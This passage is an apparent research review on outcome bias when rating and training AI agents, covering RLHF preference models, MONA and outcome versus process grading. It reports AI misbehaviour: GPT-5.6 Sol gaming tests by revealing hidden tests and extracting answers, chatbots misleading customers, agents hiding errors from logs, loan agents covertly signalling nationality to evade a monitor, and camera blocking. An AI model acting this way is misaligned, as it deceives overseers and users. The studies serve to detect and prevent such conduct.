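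Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, add a third measure, the change in expected return. It counts the reward collected plus how good the agent's situation is at the end, minus how good it was at the start. It allows for a bad starting position but not for luck along the way. For the folder example the three measures are:

| Run | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
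|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the folder first | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes it, no harm done | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Deletes it, invoices lost | −20 | −20.5 | 1.6 |

Only regret puts copying first and gives both deletions the same value. An overseer without outcome bias would compare runs by regret.

Partial return also leaves out harm that hasn't happened yet. Knox and colleagues compare two clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car has lost nothing so far. An overseer who rates a run before anybody looks for the missing invoices is similarly rating it before the harm is apparent.

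Knox and colleagues tested whether the regret model or the partial return model fits people better, using a delivery game on a grid that they taught to people recruited online. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and gains along the way. Fifty people gave 1,812 preferences between pairs of short drives. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. It also needed fewer comparisons than partial return to learn good rewards.

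Nothing in the game was random, so this doesn't show that people ignore luck. Regret fitted better because it takes account of where a drive starts and ends. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked. The follow-up paper *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when an algorithm treats judgments of decisions as judgments of results, which is also a problem.

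Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added chance to the game. The van could enter a tunnel and come out of another one picked at random, which was a good choice when it was far from the destination but a bad one when it was close. Three groups of ten people compared pairs of drives, and each group answered a different question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The second, "Which path reflects better decision-making?", was meant to bring answers closer to regret. The third, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to bring them closer to the change in expected return.

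Asking about decision-making made no statistically reliable difference. Asking which path people would rather start with moved their answers reliably closer to regret, although the researchers had intended something else. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and a single surprising result may not hold up. The experiment fits the earlier evidence that an instruction to ignore outcomes does little by itself, but it doesn't show how strongly luck swayed people in the first place.

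People's preferences also depend on what they believe about the agent. In the model proposed by Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, people judge an action by how well they expect this particular agent to carry on afterwards, not by what a perfect agent could achieve. A road along a cliff is a good shortcut for a skilled driver and a bad one for a clumsy driver. The best beliefs for an overseer to hold are therefore those that lead to the best agent after training. If an overseer's estimate of the value of one action differs by δ from that ideal, then under simplifying assumptions

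value of the trained agent ≥ value of the best trainable agent − δ / (1 − γ)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step into the future counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can lead to a loss of up to 10, because the agent may repeat the mistake at many steps. The actual loss may be much smaller.

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether seeing an agent succeed or fail changes later preferences. Some participants first watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. After filtering, each group had 46 people. Participants then compared 15 pairs of videos in which all the driving was legal, but one drive was faster and the other more cautious. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, neither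 group differed reliably from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

This is partly sensible, since a crash can be evidence that the car drives badly. But it suggests that luck in one run could influence ratings of other runs. An overseer who has seen an agent make several risky deletions without causing harm may come to think it knows what it is doing, and approve the next one more readily. The study didn't test whether luck has this effect, because the driving itself differed between its two videos.

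### A scale with a floor

Overseers often give each run a score instead of comparing runs. Suppose they use a scale from −3 to 3, the range that Baron and Hershey used for the bypass case, and rate a harmless deletion 2, a disaster −3 and a safe copy 1. The deletion then averages

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5

against 1 for copying. The algorithm does average the ratings, but it still gets the wrong answer because the scale can't register how bad the disaster was. For copying to come out ahead, the disaster would need a rating below −8.

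The averaging argument depends on ratings moving in proportion to outcomes, and people's ratings may not do so even when the scale allows it. In the Tilburg investment game, for instance, the size of the loss did not affect the reward. The ranking in the example also depends on how overseers rate the safe run. If they gave it a 2, the same as the harmless deletion, copying would rank first.

Some training algorithms cause the same problem even without biased overseers. The method Sakib studied often includes another step, which divides each attempt's difference from the group's average score by the group's standard deviation. This keeps the size of the updates steady, but it can also reduce how much a rare disaster affects training.

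Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, four that delete the folder and four that copy it, and gets the true payoffs as rewards. In 66% of such groups, nothing goes wrong. The deletions score 1 and the copies 0.5, which become +0.94 and −0.94 after the division by the standard deviation. In 29% of groups, exactly one deletion causes a disaster. The disaster greatly increases the standard deviation, so the four deletions average only −0.32. Across all groups, including the few with more disasters, the deletions average about +0.49 and the copies −0.49. Training therefore makes the agent delete more often, although every reward was correct. Without the division, the deletions would average −0.8 and the copies +0.8.

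Sakib notes that this step can change the expected update but didn't train agents on an example like this one. The calculation assumes a group split evenly between the two actions, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does in practice.

### Keeping only the best runs

Another way to train an agent is to collect many runs, keep the successful ones and teach the agent to imitate them. In the folder example, every run with the top payoff of +1 is a deletion. An agent that imitates only these runs learns to delete folders, because its training data leaves out the runs that lost invoices.

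A related method, return-conditioned learning, keeps all the runs but labels each with its result. It trains a model to predict which action was taken, given the situation and the total reward that followed. When the trained model is given a high total reward as input, it produces an action that was common in high-reward runs. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), an early example, relies on the idea that even a mediocre run is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre result. This isn't true when chance affects the result, because a good result may have come from a bad action and good luck.

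Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show this with a small gambling game. One action always earns 1. Another also earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. In the training data, the agent picks each available action equally often. Among the runs that earned 1, therefore, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the gamble. An agent that imitates those runs earns on average

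⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

even though it has asked for 1 and could have had it every time. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

They also prove that an agent trained with return-conditioned learning can reliably reach a target only if, once you know the agent's actions, learning that a run reached the target gives you no further information about how chance events turned out. A payoff of +1 in the folder example fails this test, because the folder has a 90% chance of being junk before the deletion but was junk in 100% of the deletions that earned +1.

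As a remedy, their algorithm groups the runs by what the agent did, in a way that ensures a run's group doesn't help predict its luck. It then labels each run with its group's average reward, instead of the run's own reward, and trains the agent on those labels. In the folder example, every deletion would be labeled −1.1 and every copy 0.5, so an agent asked for the best result would copy.

Paster and colleagues compared this remedy with Decision Transformer, a well-known return-conditioned method. They scaled the scores so that 1 was the best possible average. In the gambling game, the remedy scored 1.0 and Decision Transformer −0.02. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57. Going from 5% of the training data to all five million steps did not improve Decision Transformer there. In Connect Four against an opponent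 who sometimes neglects one column, the remedy scored 0.99. (The paper gives Decision Transformer 0.8 in a table but says in the text that it managed no more than 0.2.)

The remedy needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and its results can vary with the training settings. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang and Schuurmans, 2022) separates what the agent controls from what it doesn't in a different way. Its agent learns from a summary of each run's future, and a training constraint removes any information about random events from that summary. The agent did significantly better than Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

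Language models can also learn the wrong lesson from results that depend partly on chance. According to *Trade-R1* (2026), training models on financial outcomes turned them into "momentum machines" that memorised patterns and made up justifications for their decisions. The paper's proposed remedy is to check whether the evidence, reasoning and decision fit together, as well as using the market outcome. An overseer who rated investment advice by how the market moved would send much the same signal as the returns did, although training on the returns themselves isn't a case of outcome bias because they are real outcomes, not ratings.

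The methods differ in how much risk they lead the agent to take. For each method, the table shows the chance of disaster below which the agent deletes without a backup. The payoffs and ratings are the same as in the folder example, and only the chance of disaster changes.

| What training uses | The agent deletes if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| Average of the true payoffs | 2.4% |
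| Average rating on the scale from −3 to 3 | 20% |
| Comparisons of single runs by their results | 50% |
| Only the runs with the best results | 100%, with enough runs |

The first row gives the correct threshold, since 1 − 21p equals 0.5 when p is about 2.4%. Deleting is the right choice when the risk is below that threshold, so the three other methods also give the right answer there. Those methods go wrong when the risk is large enough to matter but small enough that most runs end well. The figures would change with other payoffs and ratings.

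### Learning to be too cautious

Outcome bias can also make an agent avoid risks worth taking. Suppose the company keeps monthly backups, so that deleting the wrong folder costs 2 instead of 20. Deleting then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, and it becomes the better choice. But if overseers give every successful run a 1, because the disk has room either way, and an unlucky deletion −3, deleting averages

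0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6

against 1 for copying, and the agent learns to copy every folder.

Comparing single runs particularly penalises actions that rarely succeed but are worth a lot when they do. Suppose an agent can patch a fault, which is worth 0.5, or attempt a thorough repair, which is worth 10 but works only one time in five and otherwise earns nothing. The repair is worth 2 on average but loses four comparisons in five, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it lower than the patch by ln 4, or about 1.4. The auditors whose supervisors penalised them for following up odd figures that turned out to be harmless had a similar reason to stop following them up.

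In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent learned to cross a small grid with cliffs from the preferences of simulated overseers, who made various assumptions about how often it would slip and move at random. An agent that never slipped earned an average of 7.92 when the overseers knew this, but between 1.71 and 3.49 when they assumed it slipped 10% to 50% of the time. Overestimating the agent reduced its score less in this grid. An agent that slipped half the time earned −8.45 when the overseers assumed it never did, and −7.36 when they had the right figure. Overseers who see an agent fail through bad luck and conclude that it is clumsy could also reduce its score by underestimating it, although the simulation didn't include any such overseers.

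Sakib's analysis shows how large the penalty for one unlucky failure can be. Suppose all eight attempts in a group succeed, but the grader wrongly marks one as a failure. After division by the standard deviation, that attempt scores −2.47 and each of the others +0.35. If the grader makes this mistake 10% of the time, 57% of all-correct groups contain both marked failures and marked successes. An agent penalised like this might give up a sound approach, but Sakib didn't test whether agents become more cautious.

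Sakib tested a way to reduce the effect of luck when comparing an agent's attempts. In a simulated back office, a language model with two billion parameters handled customer requests with tools that sometimes failed. In one version, all attempts at the same task faced the same schedule of faults, so differences between them depended more on the agent. The agent's final success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher on average than with separate schedules, and higher in all three repetitions. But the study did not meet Sakib's preregistered criterion for faster learning, and sharing the grader's errors across attempts made no clear difference.

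Giving both attempts the same luck wouldn't fix the comparisons in the folder example. If both faced the same folder, deleting would still win in the nine cases out of ten where the folder was junk.

A simpler remedy is to give an agent separate marks for its process and its outcome. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes such a system for agents that operate websites. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the basket because the site requires a login gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. If developers train on the process mark, the agent isn't penalised for the login page. They still have to decide how much weight to give each mark, and an overseer who knows that the purchase failed may lower the process mark too.

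### Success by improper means

An agent can also get a good result by cheating. The agent caused that result, so it isn't luck, but an overseer who looks only at the result makes the same mistake as one who rewards a deletion that turned out well by luck.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, found how much this can matter when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model tries to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

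GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software. Its time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
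| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measure of the model's abilities, and estimates above 270 hours are far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. METR also says the wording of prompts and instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

METR was measuring the model, not training it, so the figures don't show what happens when an agent learns from such scores. But the same choice comes up in training, and an overseer who counts a successful cheat as a success rewards it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds half the time. The overseer rates success 2 and honest failure −1, so honesty averages 0.5. An attempt to cheat always passes the tests and gets a 2, unless the overseer notices, in which case it gets −3. If the overseer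 notices a share d of the cheating, it averages

2 × (1 − d) − 3 × d = 2 − 5d

which is more than 0.5 whenever d is below 30%. An overseer has less reason to search the record of a run that passed every test, so outcome bias could make d smaller just where it needs to be large.

If overseers punish the cheating they catch, an agent may learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping. METR found the visible cheating partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR says it might worry more if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

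## Should evaluators see the result before they rate a trajectory?

Evaluators need to see the result to rate how well an agent served its user, but they should rate how well it chose before they see the result. An agent can mislead evaluators who don't know the result, while those who do may credit or blame the agent for luck.

### Advice that sounds good

A customer asks a shop's chatbot which of three televisions has an 8K screen. The chatbot recommends one that doesn't. The customer leaves happy and discovers the mistake at home. If the shop asks for a rating at the end of the conversation, the rating will be high.

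Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings teaches a chatbot to mislead people. A customer who rates advice before using it has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and that prediction depends partly on what the chatbot said. Training therefore rewards whatever raises customers' expectations, true or not. The problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's ratings or comparisons, whenever the benefit of the system's work comes after the rating.

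Liang and colleagues' remedy is to show evaluators a simulated outcome before they compare the conversations. After the customer decides what to buy, a language model predicts what would happen next, such as whether the television turns out to have the required feature. The simulation doesn't rely on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. They point out that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on the chatbot's words.

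They tested the idea on three kinds of advice: shopping, restaurants and online courses. The customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and picked the better of two conversations. This produced 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice, 10,000 for training.

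Liang and colleagues scored each choice by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise,

true utility = lowest price of any suitable option / price paid

A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 therefore scores 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77.

In the shopping test, a small chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. Training on ratings given after simulated outcomes reduced satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes. In the restaurant and course tests, immediate ratings also raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, and simulated outcomes improved true utility.

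Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two finished chatbots. Participants rated the service, and those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. All participants then rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
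| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, so those ratings couldn't have shown which one gave worse advice.

This is good evidence that outcomes can expose bad advice, but chance played little part in these tests. The chatbot could look up the features, so when a customer bought the wrong television, the most likely explanation was that the chatbot had said something false or left something out. Outcomes are fair evidence about a decision when they reveal something about what the agent knew and did, as these outcomes did. Liang and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that gave sound advice but got a bad result by chance.

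Their theory doesn't protect an unlucky agent either. They prove that the further evaluators see into the future, the closer their comparisons come to those of an ideal evaluator who has seen everything that happened. If evaluators see N steps ahead, the error in the difference they perceive between two runs is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is again how much each future step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is about 6.3 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 50. But in the folder example, an evaluator who has seen everything that happened prefers the careless deletion whenever the folder was junk, which is nine times out of ten.

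A good result can hide poor advice even when luck isn't involved. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer choosing among three dishwashers wants the cheapest one with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes recommends a $950 model without mentioning a $770 one that also has them. The simulated outcome shows only that the purchased model has the right racks, so the customer has no reason to complain. An evaluator would need to see the features and prices of all three to notice the omission.

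### A hidden error message

An overseer may also misjudge a run because part of the record is missing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package for graphics cards, while the overseer sees only the log. The agent can add a few characters to its command that keep error messages out of the log. If the installation works, the log looks the same whether or not the agent does this. If the installation fails and the errors are hidden, the log contains nothing about CUDA, and the overseer can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

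Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 3, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −3 and not trying 0 (invented values). An overseer who finds nothing about CUDA in the log, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, values the run at 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. On average, the agent's options compare like this:

| What the agent does | True value | Value as the overseer sees it |
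|---|---|---|
| Installs, with errors visible | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs, with errors hidden | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0 | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this overseer's comparisons teaches the agent to hide errors. It would stop hiding them only if the overseer thought a hidden failure was at least two-thirds likely, because −3 × ⅔ = −2, the value of a visible failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs when an agent makes the overseer overestimate its work by more than the best possible agent would, and looks better than that agent as a result. Here the overseer overestimates the agent's work by 1.2, compared with 0 for the best possible agent, and the work's apparent value is 1.2 instead of 0.5. When Lang and colleagues trained simple agents on this kind of problem, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing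 them exactly where the theory predicted.

The opposite fault is overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value so that the overseer underestimates its work less. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the agent installs another package, NumPy, which leaves no message when it succeeds. If the overseer tends to suspect that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce a long log that the overseer would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that an agent that is best by the overseer's ratings, but not truly best, must show at least one of these faults, provided that the overseer always sees the same thing in the same situation.

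Showing the overseer the result would solve the NumPy problem, because anyone can check whether the package is there. It wouldn't solve the CUDA problem, because an overseer who finds nothing about CUDA in the log already knows that it is missing. It would be missing whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. To tell which happened, the overseer needs to see the command that the agent typed.

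When luck affects ratings, an agent can have a reason to control what the overseer sees. In one of Lang and colleagues' mathematical examples, the agent learns to hide bad luck and to accept a penalty to reveal good luck, much as the agents in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game did with their rolls. Showing evaluators the full results would make bad luck harder to hide, while having them rate before they see the result would remove the reason to hide it.

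### Approval before the outcome

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed agents that act on approval instead of pursuing a goal. The LessWrong page *An attempt to distill the key idea behind approval* describes his rule. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Consequences matter only as far as the overseer can foresee them, so the agent may pass over an action whose benefits the overseer wouldn't anticipate.

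The overseer can still learn from past results. Someone who has seen several companies lose their invoices will rightly disapprove of the next deletion made without a backup, but they rate it before finding out what was in the folder.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on a similar idea at Google DeepMind. Their concern is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focus on the multi-step kind, where an early step sets up a later one and neither would earn the full reward alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives an action credit for what happens afterwards. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces that credit with the overseer's forecast:

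ordinary credit = reward for this step + rewards for later steps

MONA credit = reward for this step + overseer's estimate of how much it will help later

The overseer must make this estimate without observing the action's consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments, using the same ratings of individual steps for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. An evaluator checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced easy tests and poor code that scored well in training but badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent scored lower in training but better on the separate tests.

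In the second environment, the agent rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, writing a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher but raising doubts about an otherwise identical English teacher. The MONA agent didn't signal nationality in this way.

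The monitor may not have caused the secrecy. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still signalled nationality through tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention it even before training.

In the third environment, an agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the game as soon as it detected the block going in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera and score twice, but the MONA agent didn't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports that a reproduction using the public code found the same difference. Even when Farquhar and colleagues added large random errors to the overseer's forecasts, they could still find a training horizon that gave good performance without cheating.

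In a variation on the loan test, they also based approval on results. A fixed copy of a model finished the task from each summary, and the quality of its loan decision determined the approval, replacing an evaluator's rating. Training still looked only one step ahead, but the agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. Luck played no part, since nationality reliably led to the right decision. The experiment therefore shows that approval based on results can reward improper means, but it doesn't show how it rewards gambles.

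Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest, and most restrictive, is an overseer who asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. An overseer who predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues is a little less safe, but Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. Approval based on simulated outcomes is less safe still. If the overseer carries out every run and rewards the final result, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

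The MONA paper disagrees with RLHS. It suggests that for future systems that outperform people, it would be safer to collect ratings before the outcome and use other methods against problems like flattery. But it concedes that MONA can't prevent those problems, because telling users what they want to hear takes only one step.

MONA can also make an agent less capable. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating it before the game ended would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for 2025 systems. Their environments were small and designed to make cheating possible, so their results show that the method can work but not how often an agent would need it.

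### Grading answers and grading steps

Mathematics problems are convenient for comparing outcome feedback with process feedback because a computer can check the answers. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) credits the distinction to Uesato and colleagues in 2022, and reports that grading each step has since improved reasoning more than grading only the answer, particularly in mathematics. One of the studies behind this conclusion is Lightman and colleagues' *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which also released PRM800K, a collection of step-level labels, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

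Step grades and final-answer grades both have drawbacks. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that final-answer grades are fairly easy to collect but may reward a flawed run that happens to reach the right answer. *VeriGate* (2026) says final-answer grades are reliable and hard to game if the checker is trustworthy, while the models that grade steps can be biased or badly calibrated, and agents can learn to exploit them.

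In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to judge the steps of a solution using only outcomes. The model reasons through a complete solution, labels each step as valid or not, and predicts whether the solution is correct. Training rewards only the final prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, a model with four billion parameters scored 85.2 out of 100 on a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution, up from 60.3 before training. Claude-4.7-Opus scored 79.3 and o1-mini scored 87.9.

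The judge can learn about steps this way because a mistake in mathematics usually spoils the answer. Fan and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the judge's reasoning must contain about the steps. In words:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the outcome − allowance for the judge's errors − uncertainty about the outcome once the correct step labels are known

When chance decides the outcome, the last term is large and the limit guarantees little. Suppose half the agents copy the folder before deleting it, half delete it without copying, and one in ten of the deletions without a copy goes wrong. The best prediction for every run is success, which is right 95% of the time. A judge can learn to predict success every time without checking whether the agent made a copy.

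The improvement was smaller on records of AI agents' work. Fan and colleagues tested three small models on four sets of agent tasks. Averaged across the four sets, the share of runs in which each model correctly located the first error rose from 42.5% to 45.0%, from 43.7% to 49.1%, and from 41.5% to 46.0%. So small judges may be wrong about the steps more often than not, even when no result sways them.

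An evaluator who grades individual steps may still see the result first. Fan and colleagues' judge, for example, reads the whole solution, including the answer, before it labels the first step.

### Served well or chosen well?

Much of the disagreement arises because studies examine different overseer errors, and whether seeing the result helps depends on which error is likely.

| What misleads the overseer | Example | Does seeing the result help? |
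|---|---|---|
| The agent's claims | A chatbot says that a television has 8K when it doesn't | Yes |
| A gap in the record | An agent hides an error message | Only if the result fills the gap |
| Luck | A deleted folder turns out to be junk | No |
| Improper means | An agent uses nationality to get loan decisions right | No, because the good result counts in the agent's favour |

In the shopping tests, judging whether the chatbot served the customer well gave nearly the same answer as judging whether its advice was good, because a dishonest recommendation usually led to a bad purchase. The two answers can differ when luck affects the outcome. For example, an agent that deletes a folder without backing it up serves the company well if the folder turns out to be junk, but it still made a bad decision.

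A developer may need to judge both an agent's decisions and their results. Customers care about what they end up with, so a shop choosing between two chatbots should look at purchases as well as conversations. Over many customers, good and bad luck will mostly cancel out. Luck can distort the rating of a single deletion, so a developer who uses that rating to adjust an agent has more reason to collect it before evaluators see the result.

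### Ways to collect the ratings

The simplest compromise is for the overseer to rate the work, learn the result and rate again. The developer can then train on the first rating and use the second to find runs that need a closer look. Liang and colleagues collected both ratings, but only to compare finished chatbots. The average fell by 1.09 points from the first rating to the second for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and rose by 0.02 for the other. A large fall in one run's rating is a warning, but somebody still has to find out whether the agent misled the overseer or was unlucky.

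This requires an extra rating per run, and overseers may stick to their first rating to look consistent, as people did in some of the bypass experiments. The overseer could instead rate the agent's plan before work starts, in time to stop a bad one. But the agent may not follow the plan, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent explain why its action is a good idea can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

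An overseer can also give separate scores for the decision and the result, like the separate marks for website agents described in the previous section. Suppose a harmless deletion gets 2 for its result and −1 for the decision, while a safe copy gets 1 and 2. If the decision score has weight w, the totals are

deletion: −1 × w + 2 × (1 − w) = 2 − 3w

copy: 2 × w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 + w

The copy scores higher if w is above 25%. But if the good result leads the overseer to raise the deletion's decision score from −1 to 1, the deletion's total becomes 2 − w, and the copy scores higher only if w is above 50%. Having one overseer score the decision and another score the result would keep the result from affecting the decision score, but it would take more people or more computing. This proposal is based on experiments with people, and none of the studies above tested it on AI agents.

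Running the same decision several times averages out luck, but it can take many runs when disasters are rare. In the folder example, copying is worth 1.6 more than deleting on average, while the payoff from a single deletion has a standard deviation of 6.3. It would take about 62 deletions for the difference to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for a reliable result. That many deletions would lose invoices about 6 times, so the runs would have to take place in a test environment. The risk there must match the real risk, because deleting would look better than copying if fewer than about 2.4% of the test folders held something important.

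Researchers already use repeated runs to train AI judges and advisers. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), an agent stops at a random step and an AI adviser comments on its work so far. A fixed copy of the agent then finishes the task several times, and the adviser's reward depends on the outcomes. Other researchers label a step as good if runs continuing from it can reach the right answer. Fan and colleagues object that such a step may still be wrong. Their four-billion-parameter judge scored 63.8 on the test of finding mistakes without training, 61.7 after training on labels of this kind, and 77.7 after training on outcome predictions instead. Repeated runs also don't expose improper means, because an agent that signals nationality will get the loan decisions right every time.

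### Hiding the rest of the run

Hiding the final result of a long trajectory isn't enough to prevent outcome bias, because later steps reveal the outcomes of earlier ones. Suppose that at step 6 an agent deletes a folder to free disk space. At step 7 it sees that the disk has room, and at step 9 the accounting program fails because it can't find its files. An overseer who reads the whole record before rating step 6 knows that the deletion broke the program, even without the final result.

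The overseer therefore needs a transcript that ends after the agent's command at step 6 and before the computer's response. It includes everything the agent had seen by then, which puts the overseer in nearly the same position as the agent.

Truncation requires much more reading if a fresh overseer rates every step. For a 100-step run, the overseers would read 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps in total instead of 100. One overseer could instead read forward and rate each command before uncovering the response, which requires no extra reading. But by step 50 that overseer has seen 49 responses and may have decided that the agent is careless or clever, partly because of lucky or unlucky results. Truncating only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file, paying a bill or sending a message, would take less reading than truncating before every step. Somebody must choose those steps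 without looking at how the run ended, or the selection will favour the ones that went wrong.

A truncated transcript can also leave out fair evidence. For example, the agent might mention at step 8 that it had recognised the folder as one that a program rebuilds automatically, which could be a true account of what it knew or an excuse it made up afterwards. The overseer also has to guess how the agent would continue from step 6, and Dandekar and colleagues show that wrong beliefs about an agent's abilities can lead to a worse agent after training.

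Truncating the transcripts does little good if the training algorithm then adds the later ratings back in. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the deletion at step 6 with the ratings of the steps that follow. A harmless deletion leaves the agent with plenty of disk space and an easy finish, so those steps earn high ratings and the deletion gets part of the credit. After a disaster, the deletion would get part of the blame, although the overseer who rated it never saw the outcome. MONA avoids this by giving each step credit only for its own rating. The closest test of truncated ratings on AI agents is by Farquhar and colleagues, who had an AI evaluator rate the first step of programming and loan tasks on its own merits. But those runs had only two steps, so they provide little evidence of how well an overseer could rate step 6 of 100.
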